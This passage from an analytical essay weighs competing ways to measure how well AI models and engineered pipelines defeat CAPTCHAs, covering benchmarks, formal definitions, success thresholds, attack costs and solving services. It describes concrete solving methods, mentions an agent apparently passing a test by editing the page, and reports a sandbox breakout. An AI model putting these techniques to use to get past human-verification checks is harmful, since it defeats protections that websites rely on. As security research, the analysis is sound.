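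In both cases the headline would be that an AI had beaten the game. The September result, if accurate, is evidence that a model can see, reason and control a pointer across dozens of unfamiliar puzzles. The March result is evidence that an agent can get around a test whose answers are checked in its own browser, which would not work against a real service that checks answers on its own server. A minimal loop avoids the confusion because it doesn't let the model edit the page.

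Even the September result is hard to interpret. Schneier noted that none of the reports he had seen was official. The game also has no measured human success rate. One commenter on his post, who had worked in biology for years, could not get past the fourth level, a grid of vegetables, and another found the answer by trial and error. If players can keep guessing, finishing the game is closer to Success@k with no limit on k than to Pass@1. A log of Astra's attempts would show how much of its success came from guessing.

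The other result is the transcript of Claude Mythos 5 at the PyPI sign-up page. Schneier quotes an account in which the model had to pick the odd one out from a set of shapes. It went over the same images repeatedly, questioned each conclusion, and took so long that the challenge expired. At one point it failed to recognize that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window, and at another it considered whether the test was "broken by design". Capelouto (2026) reports in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* that the full transcript is 1,022 pages long.

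The transcript comes from a review Anthropic made of its own cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nobody had set out to test the model on CAPTCHAs, so the transcript has no fixed set of puzzles and no comparison with people, and is not enough to calculate a success rate. It is still useful evidence of how a strong model fails in practice. It shows the model running out of time and losing track of a window, which a test on single images would never reveal.

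The two stories involve different models, puzzles and rules about retries, so they don't necessarily conflict. A single model's performance can vary widely even within one benchmark. Opus 4.6 solved 98% of HLL's sliders but barely half of its ordered icons. A shape puzzle on one website, or a run through one game, is a very small sample of such varied performance.

### No model runs without a scaffold

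The main objection to this view is that a model has no score independent of a scaffold. The evaluator has to decide how large the screenshots are, how the model expresses a click, how many steps it gets, how long it may reason and whether it can read the page's code. A small anchor icon may become unrecognizable when the scaffold shrinks the image. A model that learned to give positions in one format may miss its target when the scaffold expects another. If such choices change the score a lot, a "native capability" score is only the model's score with the scaffold the evaluator picked.

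Reasoning settings do affect a model's score. Song, Chang and colleagues at Columbia found that commercial models became significantly more accurate when they had to reason step by step before giving coordinates. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 3.2% at its highest, an increase of about fivefold that would still matter little to a website.

The same work put Claude Opus 4.5 into three general agent frameworks and gave it 135 puzzles in each. It scored 0% in CrewAI, 1.48% in Browser Use and 4.44% in Claude Cowork, or none, two and six puzzles. With scores this close to zero, it is difficult to say how much the framework matters. Results from October 2026 are more informative. Song, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*, ran newer models on HLL puzzles with process checks, in three general frameworks that nobody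 had built for CAPTCHAs:

| Model | MobileAgent | UI-TARS framework | AppAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 11.1% | 15.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 43.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.9% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.1% | 23.3% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.5 passes two thirds of these puzzles in its best framework and about a quarter in its worst. This 40-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between models. The ranking of the models can also change with the framework. Opus 4.6 is far ahead of GPT-5.4 in MobileAgent but slightly behind it in the other two frameworks, by margins that could be chance. This weakens the argument from fairness, because a scaffold that contains nothing specific to CAPTCHAs can evidently still suit one model better than another.

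Comparisons across benchmarks are even less reliable. GPT-5.4 solved 81.5% of the Click Order puzzles in Zhang and colleagues' minimal loop, and 25.25% of the ordered icons in HLL without process checks. The puzzles differ in their pictures and perhaps in their difficulty, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the loops. A reader who saw only one of these numbers would judge the model very differently from a reader who saw only the other.

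Defenders of native scores can partly answer that these frameworks are not minimal. General frameworks often add planning, tools or memory around the model, which a bare loop is supposed to leave out. But well-known "native" results have the same flaw. Open CaptchaWorld and *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* both rely on Browser Use, so strictly speaking they measure a model with general tools. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, the list of page elements given to the model even includes some fields specific to the puzzle.

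The better reply is to concede the point and treat the loop as a convention. Official fuel-economy figures come from a standard driving cycle that few people match in practice, but buyers can still use them to compare cars. Similarly, if an evaluator publishes a general loop and keeps it fixed, the score measures what the model does in that loop. Others can repeat the measurement without having to believe that the score is a property of the model alone.

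The October results support this reply where progress is concerned. Song, Peng and colleagues tested three pairs of older and newer models: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and MiniMax M2.7 and M3. The newer model scored higher in all nine comparisons, across three frameworks. But the size of the gain varied by framework. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score rose by 56 points in MobileAgent and by 20 in AppAgent. Testing models in a fixed loop seems to be a reliable way to detect improvement on these puzzles but a poor way to measure its size.

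The convention works only if evaluators follow it, and the details are easy to neglect. HLL has a common time limit but sets step limits for each batch, which makes two of its own settings harder to compare. A step limit that seems generous for one model may also cut off another that works in smaller moves.

Models that can write their own tools pose a harder problem for this view. The Bern researchers wrote their circle-detection script by hand, so it was reasonable to credit them and not GPT-4o. A strong coding model could write a similar script during a task without help. That should count as the model's own capability, since no person did any task-specific work. But if the test only lets the model click, type and drag, the model can't run the script, and it would be marked as failing a puzzle it could have solved alone.

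## The view that the strongest attack counts, whatever it is made of

On this view, the score that matters for a CAPTCHA is the success rate of the best attack anyone can bring against it, counting every part of the attack. The idea is as old as the formal theory of CAPTCHAs. A bot that opens 500 fake accounts does the same damage to a website whether it relies on a frontier model, a small detector trained on photographs of buses, or a little geometry. If a model writes its own script in the middle of a task, an evaluator who wants to credit the model has to decide whose work the script is, but the website's owner doesn't.

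### What the formal definition covers

Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, built their definition up in steps. A test is a program V that exchanges messages with a visitor and always ends by accepting or rejecting. The success of a visitor X is the probability that V accepts, taken over the random choices of both sides:

Succ(X, V) = Pr[V accepts X]

A test is *(α, β)-human executable* if at least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β. Only an experiment can establish this, and the result may differ between groups. Colour-blind people, for example, may do badly on a test that depends on colours.

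The other half of the definition concerns machines. An AI problem is a triple (S, D, f), where S is a set of instances, D gives the probability of each instance, and f maps each instance to its correct answer. For distorted text, S contains the distorted pictures and f maps each picture to its word. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it runs in time at most τ and correctly answers an instance drawn from D with probability at least δ. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is a (δ, τ) solution and AI researchers agree that one would be hard to find.

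V is then an *(α, β, η)-CAPTCHA* if it is (α, β)-human executable and there exist a (δ, τ)-hard AI problem P and a program A such that, for every program B:

if Succ(B, V) > η, then A using B is a (δ, τ) solution to P

With α = 0.9, β = 0.8 and η = 0.01, the definition means that at least nine people in ten pass more than 80% of the time, and that anyone who writes a program that passes more than 1% of the time has nearly solved an open problem in AI. They lack only the short program A, which the definition guarantees exists.

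The definition lets B be any program, regardless of how it works, who wrote it or how many models it calls. An engineered pipeline therefore counts in full, including its detectors, votes and hand-written rules. The time B takes to run also counts towards A's limit of τ. A CAPTCHA farm falls outside the definition because human workers solve its puzzles.

The attacker also knows how V works, apart from the random choices V makes for each visitor. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted the code of every CAPTCHA to be public. They imagine a test in which visitors see a paragraph, either from a large secret book or generated by a machine, and must say whether it makes sense. The test might work well in practice, but they don't call it a CAPTCHA, because anyone who obtained the book could pass without a better algorithm. An evaluator who credits only the model treats a pipeline designer's knowledge of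 the puzzles as outside help, whereas here every attacker has that knowledge from the start.

### The win-win argument and how a shortcut breaks it

Von Ahn and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA built on a useful AI problem is beneficial whether or not a program breaks it. A program that breaks it can be applied to the useful problem, and until then websites can use the CAPTCHA to tell people from programs. They contrasted this with most assumptions in cryptography, where a break has little use outside the field.

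The argument depends on A, the program that converts a CAPTCHA solver into a solution to the underlying problem. For one design, MATCHA, they prove that A exists. MATCHA shows the visitor a picture from a known collection beside a distorted picture, and the visitor says whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. Suppose B is good at this. To identify an unknown distorted picture, A runs B on that picture paired with each picture in the collection, and then chooses at random among those that B marks as a match. If the collection holds n pictures and B passes MATCHA with probability η, A finds the right original with a probability δ of at least

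δ ≥ η / (1 + 2n(1 − η))

For a collection of 1,000 equally likely pictures and a solver that passes 99% of the time, the guaranteed chance of identifying the distorted picture is about 4.7%, compared with 0.1% for a blind guess. This is modest, but it proves that any solver that is good at MATCHA can also recognize distorted pictures to some degree.

Hardly any CAPTCHA in use has had such a proof. Yahoo's distorted-word test had none when Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that passed it about 80% of the time. They considered the program real progress in reading text, but nothing guaranteed that it could read words under other distortions. Von Ahn and colleagues could only urge researchers to look for solutions that generalise.

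An attacker has no reason to follow that advice. If a slider always leaves a faint edge at the correct position, a few lines of code can find it without advancing AI research. The website then loses its protection, even though the attack doesn't contradict the theory. A solver that exploits the edge cannot be converted into a solution to any hard problem, so the slider was never a CAPTCHA in the formal sense.

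### How often a bot has to succeed

The formal definition leaves η open, and later researchers have set it at very different values. One traditional design goal is that scripts should succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts. In *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011) thought this too ambitious, since even random guesses sometimes work, and set the limit at 1%. *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* (2021) mentions a limit of 0.6% from Elson and colleagues. The developers of reCAPTCHA were the most lenient, with a rule of thumb of 5%, according to *CAPTCHAs*, a 2010 survey by Baecher, Fischlin and colleagues.

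| Success rate above which the CAPTCHA is broken | Source of the threshold | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Traditional design goal | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.6% | Elson and colleagues | 60 | 167 |
| 1% | Bursztein and colleagues | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | Developers of reCAPTCHA | 500 | 20 |

These are averages. At a success rate of 0.01%, a bot that makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Baecher and colleagues point out that whether a given number of successes matters depends on what the CAPTCHA protects, because a bot that posts advertisements on a blog does less harm than one that breaks into email accounts.

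All four thresholds are far below the scores that people usually cite as evidence that models are bad at CAPTCHAs. A bot that matched o3's 40.0% on Open CaptchaWorld would get through about 4,000 times in 10,000 attempts. The best model's 5.9% on *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, whose puzzles were chosen to defeat such agents, would still mean 590 successes and is just above the most lenient threshold. By the security literature's standards, a CAPTCHA that a bot solves 5.9% of the time has failed, even though an evaluator interested in native capability would say the model had failed.

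Such comparisons need large tests, because a few lucky answers can put a weak solver over a 1% threshold. Bursztein and colleagues ask for at least 1,000 puzzles that the solver has never seen, so it must solve at least ten to reach 1%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved two of 135 puzzles (1.48%) in Browser Use, but a solver with a true success rate of 0.5% would do at least as well in about one such test in seven. Bursztein and colleagues also separate *coverage*, the share of puzzles a solver attempts, from *precision*, the share of its answers that are right. An attacker with a limited number of guesses can skip the puzzles its program is unsure about, so an average over all puzzles may understate the threat.

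A service can lower a bot's success rate by requiring several correct answers in a row. Von Ahn and colleagues show that a service can widen any gap between people and programs until almost everyone passes and almost no program does, if it sets enough puzzles and allows some mistakes. In practice, people lose patience before the test is long enough. If o3 solves 40.0% of puzzles, people solve 93.3% and every attempt is independent, the service would have to require six correct answers in a row to bring o3's success rate below 1%, and a third of people would then fail. Allowing a mistake or two would let more people pass but would require a longer test.

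### Attacks with little or no advanced AI

Some CAPTCHAs fail these thresholds even against blind guessing. In one rotation puzzle, the visitor turns the middle of a picture until it lines up with the surrounding ring. The puzzle has only eight possible answers, so a blind guess succeeds 12.5% of the time, or 1,250 times in 10,000 attempts.

Fehrensen and Hubler (2026) did much better than guessing in *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM*, the study from Bern University of Applied Sciences. They collected the puzzle and two others from darknet sites, where many visitors switch off JavaScript to avoid tracking. Help Net Security observes that a site without JavaScript cannot track mouse movements or time clicks, so it has to rely on the puzzle alone to tell people from bots.

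Their script for the rotation puzzle compares the picture just inside and outside the circular cut and finds the rotation at which the changes in brightness match best. It doesn't need to identify what the picture shows. The models attempted the same ten puzzles in three ways: naming the angle, picking the correct picture from eight rotated versions, and naming the angle with the script available as a tool.

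| Solver | Names the angle | Average time | Picks from eight pictures | Names the angle, with the script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 3.3 s | 50% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 10% | 2.5 s | 70% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 10% | 65.9 s | 60% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 67.0 s | 80% | 80% |
| Script alone | 100% | 0.006 s | | |

With the script, Gemini made errors only when it overruled a correct answer. In one case, a crooked original lined up best at about 129 degrees, but the site allows only multiples of 45, so the script proposed 135. Gemini detected the misalignment and answered 315 instead. When Fehrensen and Hubler gave Gemini the exact angles, it accepted all of them.

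The strongest attack on this puzzle thus contains no AI model. Adding Gemini made it less accurate and more than 10,000 times slower. But classical matching methods do not apply to another puzzle, in which the visitor finds the insects in a grid of nine pictures ranging from photographs to pixel art. Gemini solved all ten of these puzzles and GPT-4o solved eight. Ten puzzles of each kind are too few to measure success rates precisely. A solver that is right 75% of the time would get ten out of ten about once in 18 tests. This hardly affects the verdict on the rotation puzzle, since even a 75% rate would be many times the highest threshold.

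Simple attacks have succeeded against sites where much more was at stake. In 2009 Germany offered car owners up to €2,500 for scrapping an old car, first come, first served. The online application form had a CAPTCHA, and Baecher and colleagues solved 68% of a sample of its puzzles with a clustering method from the 1960s. They also read 87% of Sparda-Bank's login puzzles with ordinary text-recognition software, after removing a background grid that was always in the same place.

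*Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) makes the same point with more recent solvers for Google's reCAPTCHA, which ran two free models on a laptop without a dedicated graphics card. For grids of nine separate photographs, one model, CLIP, scores how well each photograph matches the object named in the instruction. For a single photograph cut into sixteen squares, the other model, OWLv2, draws boxes around the object, and code works out which squares the boxes cover. Neither model was trained on CAPTCHAs. On 1,000 saved puzzles, the solvers got 58% of the nine-photo grids and 43.5% of the sixteen-square grids exactly right.

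On live pages, the same system passed 92.6% of 500 sessions. The rate is so much higher partly because the system could attempt up to 20 puzzles per session, and partly because reCAPTCHA seems to accept small errors, such as including the rider when asked to select motorcycles. The median successful session took three puzzles and 57 seconds. Repetition helped the attacker here because each mistake led to a new puzzle and another chance to pass, whereas requiring six correct answers in a row makes a bot's task harder.

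The reason for the 37 failures is less clear. Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute them to reCAPTCHA's hidden risk score, which kept some sessions under suspicion until they reached the limit of 20. But image recognition seems to have mattered too, because in their data sessions with only nine-photo grids passed 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% of those in which at least half the puzzles were the harder sixteen-square kind.

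They also gave saved puzzles to a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, with written instructions. It solved 95.5% of the nine-photo grids and 50.5% of the others, beating the small models on both. But it took an average of 38 seconds on the nine-photo grids and 84 on the others, and a reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes. In a small live trial it passed the simplest sessions, and every failure was a timeout. It also cost $0.15 to $0.27 per puzzle, while the small models cost almost nothing. Sonnet was therefore the weaker attack on longer sessions, even though it would rank first by accuracy on saved puzzles.

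Training is another way to get a strong attack from a small model. In *MCA-Bench*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained a separate add-on to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, for each of 20 puzzle types. A label on each puzzle tells the system which add-on to load. The system passed 64% of the time on average, compared with 86% for people, though it beat people on seven of the 20 types. Its pass rate ranged from 1.5% for swapping the pieces of a jigsaw to 99.5% for finding a hollow pattern.

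The effect of training varied widely between puzzles. It raised the model's success rate within two attempts from 2.0% to 98.5% on distorted words, but only from 1.0% to 1.5% on the jigsaw. The two lowest rates after training, 1.5% for the jigsaw and 2.5% for a puzzle that involves arithmetic, are still above the 1% threshold, so by that standard Wu and colleagues broke all 20 types. By the 5% standard, they broke 18. The jigsaw result rests on only three successes in 200, so it could easily be chance.

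In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) solved 100% of reCAPTCHA's image puzzles with a specialised solver based on YOLO, a family of fast object detectors. Earlier attacks had solved 68 to 71%. They found no significant difference between the number of puzzles that people and their bot had to solve before reCAPTCHA let them through. Open CaptchaWorld appeared the following year, and anyone who took its low scores as a sign that image CAPTCHAs still kept bots out would have overlooked this published attack.

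### When something other than the puzzle decides

Plesner and colleagues also found that reCAPTCHA relies heavily on cookies and browser history when it judges whether a visitor is human. Sivakorn and Gottlieb began every session with a clean browser because otherwise they could not have told whether a success came from their solver or from the browser's cookies and history.

Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, measured how much these other signals matter. They built their own websites, protected them with four widely used products, and tested seven commercial solving services and eight AI browser agents. The services succeeded 100% of the time against products that rely on a visible puzzle, but averaged 23% against reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle. The main obstacle for the browser agents was the state of the browser and account they presented. Agents that had failed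 began to pass when the researchers changed that state without changing the model.

This is a large part of the web's defences. Ousat and colleagues detected one of the four products on roughly 36,000 popular sites, and about two thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3. A benchmark made of puzzles provides little evidence about the sites that use v3. The steep drops under HLL's process checks support the same conclusion, though those checks cover only actions within the puzzle.

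Companies that sell bot detection have run their own comparisons. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* covers five systems: reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, FingerprintJS Pro, Cloudflare Turnstile and the company's own Proof of Human. It reports significant differences in how well they detect AI agents. If the same agent gets past one system but not another, its model cannot be the reason. The ranking deserves caution because Roundtable sells one of the products in it. An October 2026 comparison of five systems that included Proof of Human has the same conflict of interest. It also had only about 20 trials for each combination, so a gap of ten percentage points is a difference of about two visits.

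Someone who counts the strongest attack treats the browser as part of it, so the human-verification check has failed if the attack as a whole gets through. Counting this way makes the score harder to use for any other purpose. If the pass rate rises from zero to 90% after a change of browser, the increase reflects how the check works rather than what the AI can do.

### Whether the strongest attack is the right thing to count

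A specialised solver can be excellent at its puzzle without providing useful evidence about AI models. The Bern script cannot find an insect, and its results don't show whether the next Gemini will be better at rotation. The same is true to a lesser degree of the 20 add-ons in *MCA-Bench*. If the score was already 100% without any model, an evaluator cannot use it to measure what a new model makes possible.

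Specialised solvers can also stop working when the puzzle changes. The image classifier that Plesner and colleagues trained for the nine-photo grids could recognise 13 kinds of object, so a request for a fourteenth would have defeated it. Baecher and colleagues describe how reCAPTCHA changed its distorted words soon after a researcher published an attack in December 2009, and they advise readers to treat any claim to have broken it as true only at a particular moment. Similarly, United Nations University reports that hCaptcha says its challenges "evolve in lockstep" with AI. Experiments are needed to show how well pipelines survive such changes, but a success rate is certainly incomplete without a date and a version of the puzzle.

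The reply to both points is that the defender suffers the breach either way. If a script had claimed thousands of German scrappage bonuses, the loss would have been the same even if the script could read no other CAPTCHA and a better puzzle appeared a month later. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that a service can switch to a new problem once somebody solves the old one, and that the solver cannot affect anything the old test protected before the solver existed. This is an advantage over encryption, where an attacker can store a message today and decrypt it in ten years, but it doesn't stop bots from opening accounts between the break and the switch.

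This reply is a convincing reason to fix a broken CAPTCHA, but it goes too far as a rule for what to measure, because the defender also suffers the breach when the attacker pays people to solve the puzzles. The commercial services that Ousat and colleagues tested charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand puzzles, and such services commonly combine software with human workers. If every attack counts, whatever it is made of, then any puzzle that people can solve is already broken, and no benchmark is needed to show it. The older literature avoided this problem by excluding human labour. Von Ahn and colleagues counted only programs, and the reCAPTCHA rule that Baecher and colleagues cite explicitly leaves out human solvers. This exclusion makes sense for someone studying what machines can do, but it is arbitrary from the defender's side, so the argument from harm cannot justify it.

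Researchers also cannot measure the strongest possible attack, only the strongest one that somebody has built and reported. A low score may therefore mean only that few people have tried to break a CAPTCHA, though a high score proves that it can be broken. Von Ahn and colleagues accepted this from the start, noting that nobody can prove a program will never pass a test that people pass, since the human brain is, from a mechanistic point of view, such a program.

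## The view that what a stated attacker would use should count

Nobody can test every possible attack, so on this view the evaluator first writes down a threat model that describes the attacker they are worried about. They then allow exactly the scaffolding that this attacker could build, buy or download. Human labour likewise counts if the attacker would pay for it.

Scores on the same CAPTCHA depend on which attacker the test assumes. Someone who wants ten fake accounts will probably use whatever AI assistant they already have, so a minimal agent loop is a fair test. A ticket tout who needs half a million solved puzzles can hire a programmer or pay a solving service. An AI agent that reaches a sign-up page during a task, as Claude Mythos 5 did at PyPI, has only the tools in its own scaffold, so a script it writes counts only if that scaffold can run code.

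### An attacker who can only call a model

*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attacker. The attacker sends the picture and the instruction to an AI model, submits the model's answer, and learns from the service only whether it passed. The attacker cannot look inside the model or the server, hires nobody, and writes nothing specific to the puzzle except a prompt.

They tested this attacker with seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 378 puzzles of 18 types from Open CaptchaWorld. Each attempt was a single model call that returned an answer as text, so no model had to move a pointer. With the original instructions, the average Pass@1 was 42.3%.

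Better prompts, written for each puzzle type with clearer rules and a fixed answer format, hardly changed this. They raised the average to 43.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about seven points, reaching 57.1%, while GPT-5 gained little more than one and reached 60.7%. Six puzzle types still averaged below 20%.

On those six types, Wang and colleagues also showed GPT-5 two solved examples before each puzzle. Its score rose from zero to 50% on a rotation puzzle and from 10% to 25% on Click Order. On three other types it fell to zero, from 30%, 20% and 15%, and on dice counting it stayed at zero. One of the three types asked GPT-5 to mark every patch of a picture that contained, say, a bridge. According to the logs, its score fell there because it described the example picture instead of the one it was supposed to solve. The examples also made each call two to three times slower. Some types have only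 ten puzzles, so these percentages are rough, but they are enough to show that extra help from the attacker can make the model do worse.

Wang and colleagues distinguish the native performance of off-the-shelf models, which they measure, from the "engineered attack capability" of systems such as Oedipus. They also argue that their scores effectively bound what agents with more tools could do, because tools cannot help a model that fails to find the target. The script that let GPT-4o solve every Bern rotation puzzle shows that this is wrong as a general claim. Wang and colleagues' own extra tests also suggest that it is wrong. The best of their seven models solved 16.7% of 30 spatial-relation puzzles taken from the VIPER study, whereas VIPER, with its trained detector, had solved 93.6% of a set of 100 pictures. The two sets differ in format, but hardly by enough to explain that gap. Wang and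 colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly compare their models with engineered solvers. Their scores are good evidence about the attacker they describe, but weak evidence about one who downloads a detector.

Wang and colleagues' verdicts also depend on the threshold they chose. They call a puzzle type broken if the models' average Pass@1 exceeds 40%, which is eight times the most lenient threshold in the older security literature. They redesigned one broken type, in which the visitor selects an animal, so that the visitor must click every visible eye. GPT-5's success rate fell from over 95% to zero, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 23.3%, and an attacker who can use any model will choose the one that works. They did not test the new puzzle on people.

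### From one attempt to the price of a success

Most services allow more than one attempt. Suppose a solver succeeds with probability p on every attempt, whatever happened before. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so

Success@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3 and k = 3, this is 1 − 0.343, or about 66%. The number of attempts the solver needs varies. It always makes the first, makes a second with probability 0.7, and makes a third with probability 0.49, which adds up to 2.19 attempts on average. In general the expected number is

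E[A] = (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p

If each attempt costs c, an average session costs c × E[A] and produces Success@k successes. Dividing one by the other gives the expected cost per success:

c × E[A] / Success@k = c / p

The limit on attempts does not change the cost per success. If an attempt costs 2 cents and p is 0.3, a success costs 6.7 cents whether the service allows three attempts or thirty. Wang and colleagues calculate cost per success by multiplying the cost of a call by E[A], which is correct only if attempts are unlimited. With a limit of three, their method gives 4.4 cents, which is the average cost of a session, including the roughly one-third of sessions that fail.

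All of this assumes that attempts are independent. They aren't if a solver always solves 30% of puzzles and never solves the rest, and the site shows the same puzzle again after a failure. The solver's Pass@1 and Success@3 are then both 30%. A session takes one attempt if the solver can solve the puzzle and three if it can't, or 2.4 on average, so each success costs 2.4c / 0.3 = 8c instead of 3.3c. If the site shows a fresh puzzle each time, the same solver performs as the formula predicts. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the service does after a wrong answer.

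On real pages the formula can greatly overestimate how often a solver gets through. Sivakorn and Gottlieb, who call it a simplified model, use it to estimate that a solver with 43.5% accuracy would get through within five attempts 94.3% of the time. Each of their live sessions allowed 20 puzzles, so the formula predicts almost no failures in 500 sessions, but 37 sessions failed. Besides the hidden risk score, a likely reason is that reCAPTCHA often requires more than one correct answer.

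Attempts can also depend on each other in the attacker's favour. Wang and colleagues let GPT-5 review its failed answers before it tried another puzzle of the same type. Over nine difficult types, its success rate within three attempts averaged 24.4%, compared with the 21.0% expected if attempts were independent. On the rotation puzzle, the rate was 40% instead of the expected zero, but they ran only five rounds per type, so 40% means two successes.

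Salman and Bicakci's system learns over a longer period. Each answer from its slower vision-language model becomes a training label for the fast detector, which typically learns to recognise a new kind of object after one or two puzzles, with no human labelling. As such a solver works, p rises and c falls, so a test on its first hundred puzzles would overstate the cost of its next million.

### When a pipeline repays its builders

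An attacker also has to consider what a pipeline costs to build. If building costs F and the attacker wants N successes, each success costs F/N + c/p on average. Compare a weak loop that costs nothing to set up with a strong pipeline, and mark their costs and success rates with w and s. The two cost the same in total when

N × c_w/p_w = F + N × c_s/p_s

which gives a break-even number of

N* = F / (c_w/p_w − c_s/p_s)

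The loop is cheaper below N*, and the pipeline is cheaper above it. If a success costs at least as much with the pipeline as with the loop, the pipeline's builders never recover what they spent on it, however accurate it is.

Here is an example in which every number is invented:

| | Weak loop | Strong pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $0 | $3,000 |
| Cost per attempt | 2 cents | 3 cents |
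| Success rate per attempt | 20% | 75% |
| Cost per success | 10 cents | 4 cents |
| Total for 500 successes | $50 | $3,020 |
| Total for 500,000 successes | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The pipeline saves 6 cents per success, so it breaks even at $3,000 / $0.06 = 50,000 successes. The relevant score is therefore 20% for an attacker who wants 500 accounts and 75% for one who wants 500,000. Neither score is a more correct measure of the danger, because each applies to a different attacker.

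Limits on retries make the pipeline more attractive. Suppose the service ends a session after three failures and each new session costs the attacker another 10 cents. The loop succeeds in 48.8% of sessions and the pipeline in 98.4%, so their costs per success rise to about 30 and 14 cents, respectively. The break-even number falls to roughly 18,400. Tighter limits make every attack more expensive, but they also give attackers a reason to build something better.

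### What people charge for the same work

The tout in this example would probably use neither, because CAPTCHA farms such as 2Captcha sell solved puzzles through an ordinary programming interface. At $2 per thousand, half a million solved puzzles cost $1,000.

Reports of the price differ by a factor of about ten. Wang and colleagues give 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle, or $5 to $20 per thousand. They report that 80 to 90% of answers are right at the first attempt and that waits range from a few seconds to tens of seconds. The security blogger windshock (2026) gives $0.50 to $2 per thousand. A personal blog is a weak source, but the commercial services that Ousat and colleagues tested charge $0.10 to $5, which also suggests that Wang and colleagues' range is too high. Halligan's developers intercepted a task at 2Captcha with a "rate" of 0.001. The unit isn't given, but if it is dollars per task,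 the price is $1 per thousand.

*Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* reports a field study in which Halligan did tasks through a worker account the researchers opened on 2Captcha, a service anyone can join. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Halligan solved 70.6% of 3,000 tasks. A customer of such a service cannot easily tell whether a person or a program produced the answer. The study also recorded which sites the customers wanted to access. For Arkose puzzles, every site identified was among the 2,000 most popular on the web, and more than half were in the top 500.

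AI solvers that pay for each model call are much more expensive. The costs per success below are c/p, treating each reported cost as the cost of one attempt:

| Solver | Cost per 1,000 attempts | Success rate | Cost per 1,000 successes | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedipus | $30–130 | 63.5% | $47–205 | over 100 s |
| Halligan | $24 | 60.7% | $40 | 21.8 s (median) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, nine-photo grids | $150 | 95.5% | $157 | 38.4 s |
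| Claude Sonnet 5, sixteen-square grids | $268 | 50.5% | $531 | 83.7 s |
| Human services | $0.10–5 | 80–90% | about $6 at most | seconds to tens of seconds |

The figures for Oedipus and Halligan come from Salman and Bicakci, and those for Sonnet from Sivakorn and Gottlieb. The table can't be used to rank the solvers because the puzzles differ, and the prices of model calls change quickly. Even so, the cheapest AI solver listed costs over six times as much per success as the most expensive human service. Wang and colleagues call the cost of using models on easy puzzles human-like, but they give a figure of "less than 10 cents" per success, which could be five times the top of their range for people.

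Part of Sonnet's cost comes from its scaffold. Sivakorn and Gottlieb ran the model inside a coding assistant that opened the tiles one by one and reprocessed its general instructions at each step. A nine-photo grid used an average of 272,000 tokens (the units of text and image data that companies charge for). A leaner scaffold around the same model might cost far less, so evaluators have to describe the scaffold as carefully when they report a price as when they report accuracy.

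Solvers that run on the attacker's own computer are the exception. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's two free models need a few gigabytes of storage, recognise a puzzle's pictures in under a second on a laptop, and use 10 to 15 joules of electricity per puzzle. Salman and Bicakci's system is also free of per-call fees.

An attacker who can buy a solved puzzle for 0.2 cents saves at most 0.2 cents by solving it automatically. A $3,000 pipeline with no running costs would therefore have to solve 1.5 million puzzles to recover its cost. Few attackers need that many, but a solving service might, since it can spread the cost over all its customers. An evaluator who assumes that ordinary attackers don't build pipelines may be right, but those attackers may still use one by paying a service that has built it.

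This cap applies only to attackers who can hire people. An AI agent that meets a CAPTCHA during another task may have no money and no account with a solving service. Under that threat model, the price of human labour is irrelevant and only the agent's own success rate counts. An attacker in a hurry may also pay more for a faster answer, though of the AI solvers with reported times, only the local ones are clearly faster than people.

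### Which attacker the official rules assume

Developers who test AI models for dangerous capabilities face the same choice about scaffolds. They call bringing out a model's best performance *elicitation*, and several official and company documents base it on what an attacker would use. These documents cover far more serious harms than fake accounts, so a CAPTCHA is relevant to them at most as one obstacle in a larger attack.

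The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, states this view most explicitly. Its safety chapter treats four kinds of risk as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. Under Appendix 3.2, companies that sign the code must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", through means such as scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning. They must also "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". The attacker therefore depends on the company's own risk scenario, and could be a lone amateur or a well-funded group.

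A further clause, unrelated to attackers, requires the tests to "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)", based on the products that the company plans or that others have built on similar models. In an FAQ, the European Commission lists the paragraph containing this clause among the provisions on models used as agents. A company that sells a browser agent could not meet the requirement by testing the model on still images.

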